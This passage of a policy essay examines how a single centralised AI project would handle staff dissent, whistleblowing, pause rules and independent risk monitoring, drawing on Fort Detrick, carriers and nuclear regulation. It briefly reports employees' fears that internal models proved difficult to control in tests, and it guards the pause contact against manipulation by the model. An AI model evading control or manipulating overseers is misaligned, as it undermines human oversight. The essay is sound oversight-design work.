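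### What it would lose

A single site has no others to compare itself with. Rochlin and colleagues found that aircraft carrier crews changed constantly and that sailors moving between ships spread good methods through the fleet. Frontier AI companies get some of the same benefit when staff move between them. In a single project, everyone might learn the same habits from the same managers.

Concentration also leaves fewer outsiders nearby to notice an accident. A neighbour from another organisation noticed the spray at Fort Detrick, which may have lasted three hours, but apparently none of the plant's own workers did. Similarly, Hugging Face noticed its break-in before OpenAI did.

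If frontier work were concentrated in a few sites, staff who objected to a project's safety practices would have fewer places to go. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. If one project had held a monopoly, they would have had to stay or leave the field. Some staff in that position might argue harder because they could not move to a competitor, but others would keep quiet to protect their careers.

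Surveys could show how willing staff are to speak up, but no respondent to Manheim's survey listed a BSL-4 laboratory. The evidence for Fort Detrick is even weaker. Miller and Franz quote one senior scientist who described an atmosphere of "fear and mistrust". A government planning an AI site could survey the companies' staff anonymously before the move and every year afterward to see whether they become more afraid to report mistakes.

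### Disagreement that reaches the public

AI staff now voice serious disagreements in public. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that those models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared executives would put profit before safety.

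Because the sources were anonymous, readers can't tell how common these views are. But some senior staff have voiced similar worries under their own names. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". In response to the report, OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

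In a classified project, an employee who took safety concerns to a reporter could go to prison, and officials could decline to comment. The public and members of Congress without the right clearance would hear less. Staff who go to reporters may have lost faith in their employer's own procedures. A central project would need internal channels that work much better than the companies' current ones, because the external channels would be mostly closed.

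### Dissent channels, pause rules and separate risk monitoring

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that has to resolve a disagreement as well as record it. It is modeled on a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which a panel of three reviews a technical objection. The panel's members ideally have relevant expertise and work outside the objector's chain of command. The objector can appeal. In the AI project, the objector could also stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case. This would address the failure at Fort Detrick, where workers closed the first report of the leak without settling whether it was true.

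Anonymity matters because agencies have sometimes retaliated against people who used such channels, despite rules against it. The law protects federal contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but that is hard to prove when experts dispute the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

The proposed pause rule resembles the carriers' practice. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated person, who would have no dealings with the model and so could not be manipulated by it. The employee might have to justify the halt within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board of technical experts would make the final decision. Toyota lets its factory workers stop a production line in much the same way.

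The time limits are important because false alarms add up. If 1,000 people can halt a run and each does so wrongly once every five years, there will be 200 false alarms a year. The project would lose about 2% of its training time if each pause lasted an hour, and more than half if each lasted a day. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse the rule and offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause. That version would be slower in a real emergency.

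The board would also have to approve each major step, such as starting a training run or letting staff use the finished model. Before each vote, the developers would present a safety case, a structured argument that the step is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing one for systems much more advanced than today's, and concludes that long pauses are likely. A single project could set one limit for everyone without pressure from domestic competitors, though the pressure to beat China would remain.

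Finally, a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each step and have no part in deciding whether to proceed. People who want a project to continue may lower their estimates without meaning to. In a 1983 report, the National Research Council warned that mixing the two jobs could distort judgements of risk, but it did not recommend separate staff, because it feared that they would communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse favours full separation, with regular meetings to share information. To avoid the position of NASA's safety staff, the team would also need its own budget and its own access to test results.
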